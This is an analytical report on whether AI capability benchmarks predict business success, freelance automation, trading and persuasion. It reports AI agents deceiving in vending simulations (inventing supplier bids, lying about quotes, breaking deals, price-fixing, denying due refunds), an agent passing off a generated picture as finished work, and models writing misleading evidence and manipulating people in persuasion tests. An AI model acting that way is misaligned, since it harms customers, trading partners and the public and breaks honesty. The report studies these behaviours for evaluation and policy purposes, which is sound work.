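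The best-known simulation comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives each agent $500, an empty vending machine and a daily fee of $2. The agent searches the web for wholesalers and emails them, and another AI model writes the replies using real information about each company. A second agent stands in for human workers by filling the machine, setting prices and collecting cash. A formula determines customers' purchases, which fall as prices rise and vary with the weekday, season and weather. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth, which is its cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock.

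Each task is easy, but results varied widely between runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. It increased its net worth in only three of the five runs, so those three must have averaged over $3,300 while the other two made no profit. In the shortest run, the agent believed a delivery had arrived because the expected date had come. It failed to stock the machine, declared the business closed and then tried to report a $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

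Stronger and weaker models failed in similar ways, usually by misjudging when an order would arrive and then trying to solve the wrong problem. Running out of memory does not alone explain these failures, since across the nine models, the day an agent's memory filled up correlated only weakly (0.17) with the day its sales stopped.

Epoch AI has since published Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) values for all nine models. The table uses the latest version of each model available at the time.

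| Model | ECI | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 141.5 | $907 | $369 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 135.8 | $338 | $157 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 135.6 | $274 | $274 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 134.3 | $2,218 | $476 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132.7 | $594 | $439 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 130.4 | $572 | $476 |
| GPT-4o | 129.4 | $335 | $266 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 127.4 | $373 | $264 |
| GPT-4o mini | 126.9 | $582 | $421 |

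A rank correlation compares the order of the models in two lists and ignores the size of the gaps. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here the squared differences add up to 106, so ρ is 1 − 636/720, or about 0.12. The index was almost no help in predicting which of these models would make money. But nine models with five erratic runs each can't rule out a strong relation, since the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.7.

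Vending-Bench 2, the successor, is longer and harsher. According to Epoch AI, each run simulates a year of business with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and the score is the final bank balance. Newer models have earned much more on it. Futurism reports an average of just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro and just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6. In a version where three models competed, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, a record according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The three results follow the same order as the models' index values (153, 155 and 162). Andon Labs estimates that a skilled human strategy could make about $63,000.

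Some models are exceptions to the upward trend. Claude Opus 4.8 is almost three points above Opus 4.6 on the index, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls its performance a step back. Claude Fable 5, which had the highest index value of any model at its release, also underperformed, according to the news tracker Distill Intelligence.

Even when an AI agent gets good results, they should be compared with those of a simpler method. *AutoVend* (2026) simulates a network of machines in which every restocking requires a paid visit. Four of the five AI agents tested did worse than a fixed stock-control rule, which couldn't answer any benchmark questions.

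### Profit from lies and price-fixing

Some of the simulated profit may have come from conduct that would be illegal or ruinous in a real business. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 set its record while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that warranted refunds. The competing models also coordinated prices, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

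Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less. Andon Labs found no instance of the deception it had seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, although Opus 4.8 still joined some price cartels. Honesty doesn't clearly explain the lower earnings, because Fable 5 was less honest and still wasn't a top earner. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. It also lied to a supplier about a competitor's lower quote.

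These models differ in too many ways to tell how much of the $11,182 came from skill and how much from deception. A cleaner test would be to run one model with and without a monitor that blocked lies and collusion, and compare the balances. The score also omits the fines, lawsuits and lost customers that deception might lead to in a real market.

### Claude's shop in Anthropic's office

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Staff from Andon Labs filled the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

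Claudius lost money, and Anthropic writes that it would not hire Claudius for the job. Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, but when someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. After a joke request made tungsten cubes popular, it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, which caused its steepest loss. Customers also talked it into discounts and free goods. When one of them questioned offering a 25% staff discount when almost all the customers were staff, Claudius announced it would abolish discount codes, but brought them back within days.

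Most of these errors came from conversations with customers, and in Vending-Bench the customers can't talk. An agent could therefore do well in the simulation without being firm with customers, which the real shop required. The real customers were also unusually difficult, because many Anthropic employees were trying to trick the agent for fun.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by the later part of a second phase. Anthropic had replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had also given Claudius a customer database, a web browser, a display of what each item had cost and a way to collect payment before ordering. A separate agent took over custom merchandise, and many of its products made a decent profit.

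Anthropic considers a new procedure one of its most effective changes. Staff instructed Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a request, so customers got higher prices and longer but more realistic waits. A "CEO" agent that supervised Claudius was much less useful. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. The CEO agent ran on the same model as Claudius, so it had many of the same weaknesses.

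The model and the tools changed together, and customers gradually tired of pressing Claudius for deals, so Project Vend can't show how much each change contributed to any improvement. Sonnet 4 scores only half a point higher than Sonnet 3.7 on the index, well within the margin of error, while Sonnet 4.5 scores about five points higher. General ability is therefore unlikely to explain much of any improvement that came before Sonnet 4.5.

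Serious errors continued. Claudius and its CEO were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. People had to step in repeatedly, so the profits of the second phase came from the combined work of humans and agents.

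### Shops with a lease and employees

By August 2025, Andon Labs had put seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with agents making all the business decisions, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In each of the shops and cafés that followed, a lead agent hires people for the physical work and directs other agents that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries (Fortune, 2026).

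Andon Market, a shop run by an AI agent called Luna, opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Its owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) lists word games and books about AI among Luna's choices. Employees greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), so some of what customers like about the shop may be the employees' work.

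Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Distill Intelligence reports sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor for Mona, another of Andon Labs' agents. Sales are a poor measure of success, because a shop can sell a lot by charging too little, as Claudius did with its metal cubes. These shops show that an agent backed by a company can get a landlord, suppliers and employees to deal with it. But they are too few and too different to show whether a more capable model would run a shop better.

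### Real freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) lets researchers give many models the same paid work. Its 240 projects include architectural plans, animations, games and data analysis. Professionals, mostly freelancers on the job site Upwork, had already completed them. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200.

An agent receives the original brief and files. Three judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The judges agreed 94.4% of the time.

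When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 6 projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. Many failures were basic, such as corrupted files or an 8-second video in place of an 8-minute one. Professionals had charged $1,720 for the 6 completed projects, about 1.2% of the value of the whole set. Mazeika and colleagues call the $1,720 "dollars earned", but no client paid the agent. None of the projects require talking to the client, so the index doesn't test the kind of conversation that cost Claudius so much.

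By July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of this gain probably came from better tools. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that earlier agents had a budget of $30 per project, while Fable 5 had $150. Fable 5 also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised its work until it was good enough or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this criticism improved results, but does not say by how much.

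Misleading work is a problem here too. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, although its 3D model was crude. People accepted 6.3% of GPT-5.5's projects, while an AI judge accepted 17.9%, so a customer who relied on the AI judge would have paid for a lot of unusable work.

### Would general scores have predicted the gap?

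In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the model had an automation rate of 41.3%, or 99 of 240 projects. The rate was 21.3% (51 projects) for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% (50) for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% (43) for the earlier Fable 5.1. The order of those three could easily be luck, but Fable 5.2's lead of 48 projects over Opus 5.5 is too large to be explained that way.

Nine other benchmarks in Anthropic's table have scores for all four models, and Fable 5.2 has the highest percentage on all nine. From those scores, a reader could have predicted that it would lead on the RLI, but not by how much. Its median lead over the next best of the four was 4.6 percentage points on the nine benchmarks, compared with 20 on the RLI.

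Score gaps on different tests aren't directly comparable, because the same difference in ability produces a smaller gap near 0% or 100%. The S-shaped formula behind the Epoch index can roughly correct for this. If every benchmark separates models equally sharply (α = 1), Fable 5.2 leads by about 0.95 units on the RLI and typically 0.2 on the others, so its RLI lead is still surprisingly large.

Only one benchmark, a robotics simulation, showed a similar lead, at 25.5 points. Anthropic calls Fable 5.2 its best model for designing objects in 3D, and the freelance projects include 3D models, buildings and animations. An improvement specific to spatial work could therefore explain much of the gap. Differences in tools could also have contributed.

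Ten models appear in both Scale AI's July 2026 ranking and Epoch AI's general index. The rank correlation between the two is 0.84, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.96, so models that scored higher on the index clearly tended to complete more projects.

Release date was an even better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The newest models had the highest index values, but they also had larger budgets and better tools. Among the six models released in 2025, the rank correlation with the index was only 0.31. Gemini 3 Pro scored three points higher than Opus 4.5 on the index but completed 3 projects, while Opus 4.5 completed 9. Each of the six completed between 2 and 9 projects, so luck on a few projects could have changed their order. The index therefore predicts progress across generations much better than differences between models released in the same year, though the test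 within a single year is weak.

### Two weeks of trading

Trading has an unambiguous score and involves no physical stock. In late 2025, the company Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, in which six models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 of real money. All six had the same instructions and traded for just over two weeks, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. The table gives the final balances from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

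| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Together the models lost about 30% of the money, and the more capable ones generally lost more. The rank correlation between general capability and final balance is −0.89, using index values that Epoch AI published soon afterwards and assuming that Grok was Grok 4.

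If the six models had finished in random order, a correlation this strong in either direction would occur about 3% of the time. But their results were not independent, because they all traded in the same market during the same fortnight. Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini bet on falling prices more often than the others, and they took the last three places. A single market movement could therefore explain much of the ranking, and the order might have been reversed in a different fortnight.

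Two weeks is also too short to tell skill from luck. Suppose a skilled trader's average yearly profit equals one standard deviation of their yearly results, which would be very good. An unskilled trader takes the same risks and breaks even on average. If their bets are independent and their results are normally distributed, the skilled trader has about a 76% chance of being ahead of the unskilled one after a year, but only about a 56% chance after two weeks. Nof1 put $320,000 into the next season, which added US shares. Gemini 3 Pro led on the first day, according to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off*, but one day is even weaker evidence than two weeks.

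### Whose money was it?

None of these agents owned what it earned, so at best the results measure how well a model can make money for someone else. The money in Vending-Bench was imaginary, and the "dollars earned" in the RLI were fees that human professionals had charged for the same work. Nof1 put up the money in Alpha Arena, and Andon Market's owners provided Luna's $100,000.

The owners also controlled the agents' spending. Even in the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius could not pay for goods online and had to go through a person for every purchase. This prevented some bad decisions, but it also makes the shop's results weak evidence about what an agent would do with its own bank account.

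Owners can keep an unprofitable agent in business. Claudius, an AI shopkeeper run by Anthropic, lost money in its first phase, but the company later opened branches in New York and London because employees there wanted them.

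## Whether more capable models persuade better

A chatbot needs no money, stock or lease to change someone's mind, so persuasion avoids many of the obstacles that AI shopkeepers faced. If capability leads directly to influence, persuasion is a likely place to see it. But most of the large experiments have compared models by size, which is only a rough measure of capability. Larger models usually score higher on benchmarks than smaller ones in the same family, but a new small model can outscore an old large one.

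### Size and single messages

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on ten US policy issues, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. Each model wrote arguments of about 200 words. Almost 26,000 American adults gave their opinions, some after reading one argument, while a control group read nothing. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement between readers and the control group.

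The smallest model had 70 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The largest were probably Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, though their developers have not published the models' sizes. The other 22 models all received the same training in following instructions, so differences in that training could not explain the results.

A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. Each tenfold increase in parameter count added about 2.9 points (1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm), so each additional parameter adds less as models grow.

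The gains may shrink even faster among the largest models. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has only 7 billion parameters. On the best-fitting curve, a model ten times larger than these leading models would gain less than 1 point, and one a hundred times larger would gain only 1.25 points. This forecast is uncertain, because another type of curve, which fitted somewhat worse, implied gains of up to 5 points.

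Larger models may have been more persuasive mostly because they more often did what the researchers asked. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each message one point for being readable, one for staying on topic and one for arguing the assigned side. They estimated that models averaging 2 points or less persuaded nobody. After adjusting for this score, they found no significant relation between model size and persuasiveness.

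If a competent message moves readers by 8 points and a botched one has no effect, a model that botches half its messages will average 4 points, one that botches a tenth will average 7.2, and one that botches none will average 8. Even a model a hundred times larger can't improve on 8 by making fewer mistakes. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo already had full marks for completing the task, so this would explain why persuasiveness levels off among the most capable models.

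Task completion is only a plausible explanation, because nobody assigned it at random and larger models may also have improved in ways the researchers did not measure. The explanation also applies to a very easy task. A conversation, in which the model has to answer objections, leaves more room for a capable model to do better.

### Conversations, training and instructions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, tested conversations with AI models on nearly 77,000 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with a model for up to ten turns, and rated the statements again. The researchers measured a model's scale by its compute, the amount of calculation used in its initial training.

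Hackenburg and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in compute raised persuasion by 1.59 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.07 to 2.13. They put the persuasive effect of the leading models of the time at 10.6 points, so a model with ten times the compute would be expected to reach about 12.2.

The relation was clear among open models that the researchers had given identical chat training, where a tenfold increase added 1.83 points. It nearly disappeared among models that companies had trained in their own ways, where the estimate was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. People mostly use models of this second kind.

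Differences in post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, probably explain much of this. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, while its August 2024 version, thought to be the same size, moved it by 8.6. Grok 3 had an estimated 12 times as much compute as either, but moved opinion by only 9.1 points.

The table compares several ways of making a model more persuasive. The last column gives the increase in compute that would produce the same gain, assuming each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 points.

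| Change | Gain in percentage points | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 | about 160-fold |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.32 | about 29-fold |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | about 28-fold |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 | about 2-fold |

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to pick the draft reply that it predicted would change the person's opinion most. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. It then persuaded people at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was trained with about 50 times as much compute. The method added only 0.63 points to the companies' own models, perhaps because their draft replies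 were too alike for the choice to matter much.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, found a similar pattern when AI models tried to persuade another AI model. Stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 did better, but a 3-billion-parameter model did about as well as large models after being trained to persuade. A general score can therefore be a fair guide to how well a model persuades, but it can be a poor one if the model has been trained to persuade.

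In the British experiments, the models and instructions that produced the most checkable factual claims tended to be the most persuasive. The number of these claims per conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among the companies' own models. The claims did not have to be accurate to persuade people. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Knowledge benchmarks penalize wrong answers, but the people in these conversations often had no way to spot them.

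Inaccuracy was probably a side effect of making so many claims. Llama 3.1 405B was no more persuasive when told to make up information than when told to use facts.

### Four frontier models on two issues

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, directly compared leading models from four companies. In November 2025, they recruited about 6,000 Americans. Most talked with a chatbot about either a $15 minimum wage or lower college fees for illegal immigrants, and the chatbot argued against the view they already held. The rest formed a placebo group that had no such conversation. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, compared with the placebo group.

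| Model | Overall | Told only to persuade | Told to use information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The overall order held on both issues. The overall figures have standard errors of 3 to 5 points, partly because persuasion was much easier on some issues and sides than others. The minimum-wage results are more precise, with standard errors of 1.4 points. On that issue, Claude's 6-point lead over Grok is unlikely to be due to chance, but its 2.2-point lead over GPT-5 could easily be.

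This order does not match the models' general scores. Gemini 3 Pro scores higher on Epoch AI's index than Claude Opus 4.5, which is a stronger model than Sonnet 4.5, yet Gemini 3 came third. When xAI released Grok 4, it reported a score of 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, about double the score of OpenAI's earlier o3. Grok was still the least persuasive of the four. Four models are too few to show that capability and persuasion are unrelated, but choosing among them by general score would not have identified the most persuasive one.

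The models' ranking also depended on their instructions. GPT-5 came first when told only to persuade and last when told to use information. Chen and colleagues found no overall benefit from the information instruction, although they had copied it from the British experiments. Without that instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to act, for example by signing a petition. People changed their opinions more in conversations with more of these appeals, but a model may make such appeals more often to people who already seem to be changing their minds.

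Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Part of their evidence is that these models beat campaign advertisements, while an earlier study found Claude about as persuasive as humans. But the studies differ in more than the age of the models. A rough check is possible because the same researchers tested Grok 4 in both August and November. On the minimum wage, the other three companies' models beat Grok by an average of 1.2 points in August, and their newer models beat it by 4.2 in November. The increase fits the claim that newer models persuade better, but it is small enough that it could be chance, and in August, unlike in November, the chatbots argued only one side of each issue.

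Some evidence points to a stronger link. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between general capability and success at persuading people in conversations on nine controversial topics. Weaker models often left people more convinced of their original view. A few models with this effect could produce a strong correlation even if the best models were about equally persuasive.

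### Differences between studies

Pooling studies should help separate the model's effect from other factors, but few suitable studies were available. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found only seven that compared AI with human persuaders closely enough, and these provided 12 estimates. On average, AI and humans were about equally persuasive, differing by 0.02 standard deviations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) later found that newer systems were more persuasive than experts.

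Chance could not explain about 76% of the variation between the 12 estimates. No factor significantly explained it on its own, whether model family (GPT-3, GPT-4 or Claude 3), subject, or whether people read one message or had a conversation. When Hölbling and colleagues analyzed all three factors together, the factors explained 82% of the differences between studies. In that analysis, the older GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4.

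That result deserves little weight. The analysis estimated six numbers from 12 data points, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may fit noise. The data also can't reliably separate the effect of a better model from the effect of conversation, because every GPT-3 estimate comes from single messages and every Claude estimate from conversations. Only GPT-4 appears in both formats, and its conversations were about politics while its single messages were about health.

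### Nine tests of the same fifteen models

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) avoided this problem in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* by running nine published, automated tests on the same fifteen models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. In seven of the tests, the model being tested tries to persuade another model, GPT-4.1 mini. The other two score a piece of writing.

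One test gave unreliable results, so the main analysis uses the other eight. Dementaviciute and colleagues measured general capability by averaging each model's standardised scores on two benchmarks, one for knowledge and reasoning, the other for following instructions. The table gives the rank correlation between capability and the score on each persuasion test.

| Test | What the model has to do | Correlation with capability |
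|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a debatable claim | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human's text more persuasive | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Trick another model into saying a secret word | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant character into a harmless request | 0.50 |
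| MakeMePay | Con another model out of money | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Convince another model of a false fact | −0.57 |

A researcher who used only the first test would conclude that persuasion is almost the same thing as general capability, but using only the last test would lead them to conclude that more capable models are less persuasive.

The tests also ranked the models differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.25 between pairs of tests and a maximum of 0.73. Seven different models came first on at least one of the nine tests, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Noise is not the main reason for the disagreement. When Dementaviciute and colleagues split the questions in eight of the tests in half, the two halves of each test ranked the models consistently. Correcting for the remaining noise raised the average correlation only to 0.29.

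Part of the limited agreement came from general capability. Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat had a correlation of 0.56, but it fell to about zero once Dementaviciute and colleagues controlled for capability. This suggests the two tests were correlated only because more capable models tended to do better on both.

The smallest models scored near the bottom on most tests. Among the ten mostly small models that the researchers ran on their own computers, the average correlation between tests was 0.35. Among the five most advanced models, it was 0.00, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.19. Knowing which of these five was best at one kind of persuasion therefore didn't help predict which was best at another.

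The narrow range of scores may explain some of this, since the three most capable models all scored between 90.7% and 91.7% on the knowledge benchmark. The checks for noise used all fifteen models, and a test that can easily distinguish a small model from a large one may not reliably distinguish two of the best. But the leading models also differ in which requests they comply with.

### Ability and willingness

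In the False Claim test, a model receives a question and a wrong answer, and has to write misleading evidence for that answer. Each model gets 120 questions and writes one paragraph per question for each of eleven strategies, such as appealing to authority. The score is the share of these 1,320 paragraphs after which GPT-4.1 mini gives the wrong answer.

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but it corrected the false claim in 64% of its paragraphs. Claude Fable 5.1 declined, by either refusing or correcting the claim, 84% of the time. EXAONE 4.0.1 32B, a much weaker model from the South Korean company LG, did so only 12% of the time. More capable models declined more often (a correlation of 0.76), and models that declined more often scored lower (a correlation of −0.81).

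The results look very different when they include only the paragraphs that argued for the false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol then succeeded 91% of the time, while the median model managed 63%. If we assume that its corrections never misled anyone, its score over all the paragraphs is

0.36 × 0.91 ≈ 0.33

where 0.36 is the share of paragraphs in which it argued as asked. A model with the median success rate that declined as rarely as EXAONE would score 0.88 × 0.63, or about 0.55. The test would rank it well above GPT-5.6 Sol, although it is much worse at deceiving when it tries.

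The 91% may somewhat overstate ability, because GPT-5.6 Sol in effect chose which paragraphs to write and may have picked the claims that were easiest to believe. Even so, the negative correlation between capability and the False Claim score seems to come mostly from models' willingness to write the paragraphs.

Outright refusals, which Dementaviciute and colleagues scored as zero, had a similar effect on other tests. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to play MakeMeSay at all, and both it and GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every attempt at MakeMePay. Leaving out these refusals raised the average correlation between tests from 0.25 to 0.34, which is still weak. The data still included indirect refusals like GPT-5.6 Sol's corrections.

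Models rarely refused the five tests of honest persuasion, and scores on those tests had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with only 0.03 for the three tests that require manipulation. Claude Fable 5.1 was one of the top two models on four of the five honest tests and one of the bottom two on all three manipulative ones. Eight tests are too few to be sure of this split, and it was no longer statistically significant after Dementaviciute and colleagues accounted for having tried 18 ways of grouping the tests. GPT-4.1 mini may also be persuaded by different arguments than people are.

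How often a model manipulates others without being asked is a separate question from how well it persuades. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) reports how often six leading models manipulated others in six settings, including negotiations and office-style tasks. The average rank correlation between settings was 0.055, so a model that manipulated more often than the others in one setting was hardly more likely to do so in another. Manipulation depended most on instructions and incentives in some settings, and on task difficulty in others.

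A model that manipulates more often does not always persuade more people. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, when the researchers told it to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. The two versions changed people's opinions about equally often. In conversations about investments, telling the model to manipulate did strengthen more people's beliefs.

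### Manipulation in release rules

These distinctions matter because AI companies now test for manipulation before releasing a model. Under the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, providers of the most capable models commit to assessing "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk, as Dementaviciute and colleagues note. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also covers manipulation. The AI Act itself is narrower because, according to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

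Akbulut and colleagues point out that both the Act and the Code define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Testing a model against such a definition before release is hard, because researchers can't ethically do significant harm to volunteers. The DeepMind experiments used invented investment funds and food supplements, with a few dollars at stake. Counting manipulative tactics in a model's replies would be much easier, but the public-policy results suggest that the count would poorly predict how many people change their minds.

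Rules that apply only to the most capable models will also miss some persuasive ones. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg says that further training can make even a tiny model that anyone can download match the persuasiveness of the largest commercial systems. A political group could do this with a model far below any threshold for capability or compute. The leading models are still worth testing because they reach more people and may be harder to detect when they mislead, but a threshold based on general capability will not reliably identify the models that pose this risk.

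Release rules also need to account for safeguards failing. On the False Claim test, the relevant figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 33% if its safeguards hold and closer to 91% if a user gets round them. Ability matters even more for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it to stop refusing. Outside researchers usually see only the released version, but developers can test a model both before and after its final safety training, as OpenAI has done with MakeMePay and MakeMeSay.

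Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend that evaluators choose several tasks that match the risk in question, report direct and indirect refusals separately from success, and check automated results against human judgements. Trying several sets of instructions on each task would also make sense, because a regulator who had tested GPT-5 only with the information instruction would have recorded an effect of 11 percentage points for a model that could reach 20.

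## From changed opinions to donations, signatures and lasting effects

Persuasion experiments usually ask people for their opinion a few minutes after they read a message or talk to a chatbot. Their answers are a kind of test score. A shift in those answers is useful to campaigns and charities only if it predicts whether people will vote, sign or donate, sometimes months later. Researchers can also ensure that participants have the conversation, which nobody can do outside an experiment.

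### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues report four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI model. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic. The table shows each human group's effect compared with the control group, and how much larger AI's effect was.

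| Human persuaders | Number | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople recruited at random | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policies to argue for, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a first prize of £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each of the 275 laypeople and debaters separately, and none matched AI's average effect.

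The researchers first tried to close the gap by coaching 43 of the debaters, who practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In comparisons within the same experiment, AI led by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after it. The debaters themselves improved by about 1 point, which could have been due to chance.

Making the AI's replies shorter and slower worked much better. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

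The slower AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of just 0.05 with people's feeling that the persuader had lied.

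Since the researchers assigned the speed and length limits at random, the limits must have caused the drop in persuasion. It is less certain that the missing claims caused it, because the limits also made replies shorter and slower. Either way, AI's lead over experts came largely from how much it could write in the time available. Benchmarks mostly measure whether answers are right, and even a weak model can write faster than an expert. So AI's lead over people is poor evidence that a higher-scoring model would have a bigger lead.

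### Money for charity

The fourth experiment measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a text conversation with a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher after talking to the AI, and those who gave also gave more.

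People donated real money, but they had only just received it from the researchers. AppcoUK's earlier donors gave about £36 each. The canvassers also had to type, although much of their skill may lie in how they talk to people. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only AI fundraiser, so the experiment can't show whether more capable models raise more money.

### Signing a petition

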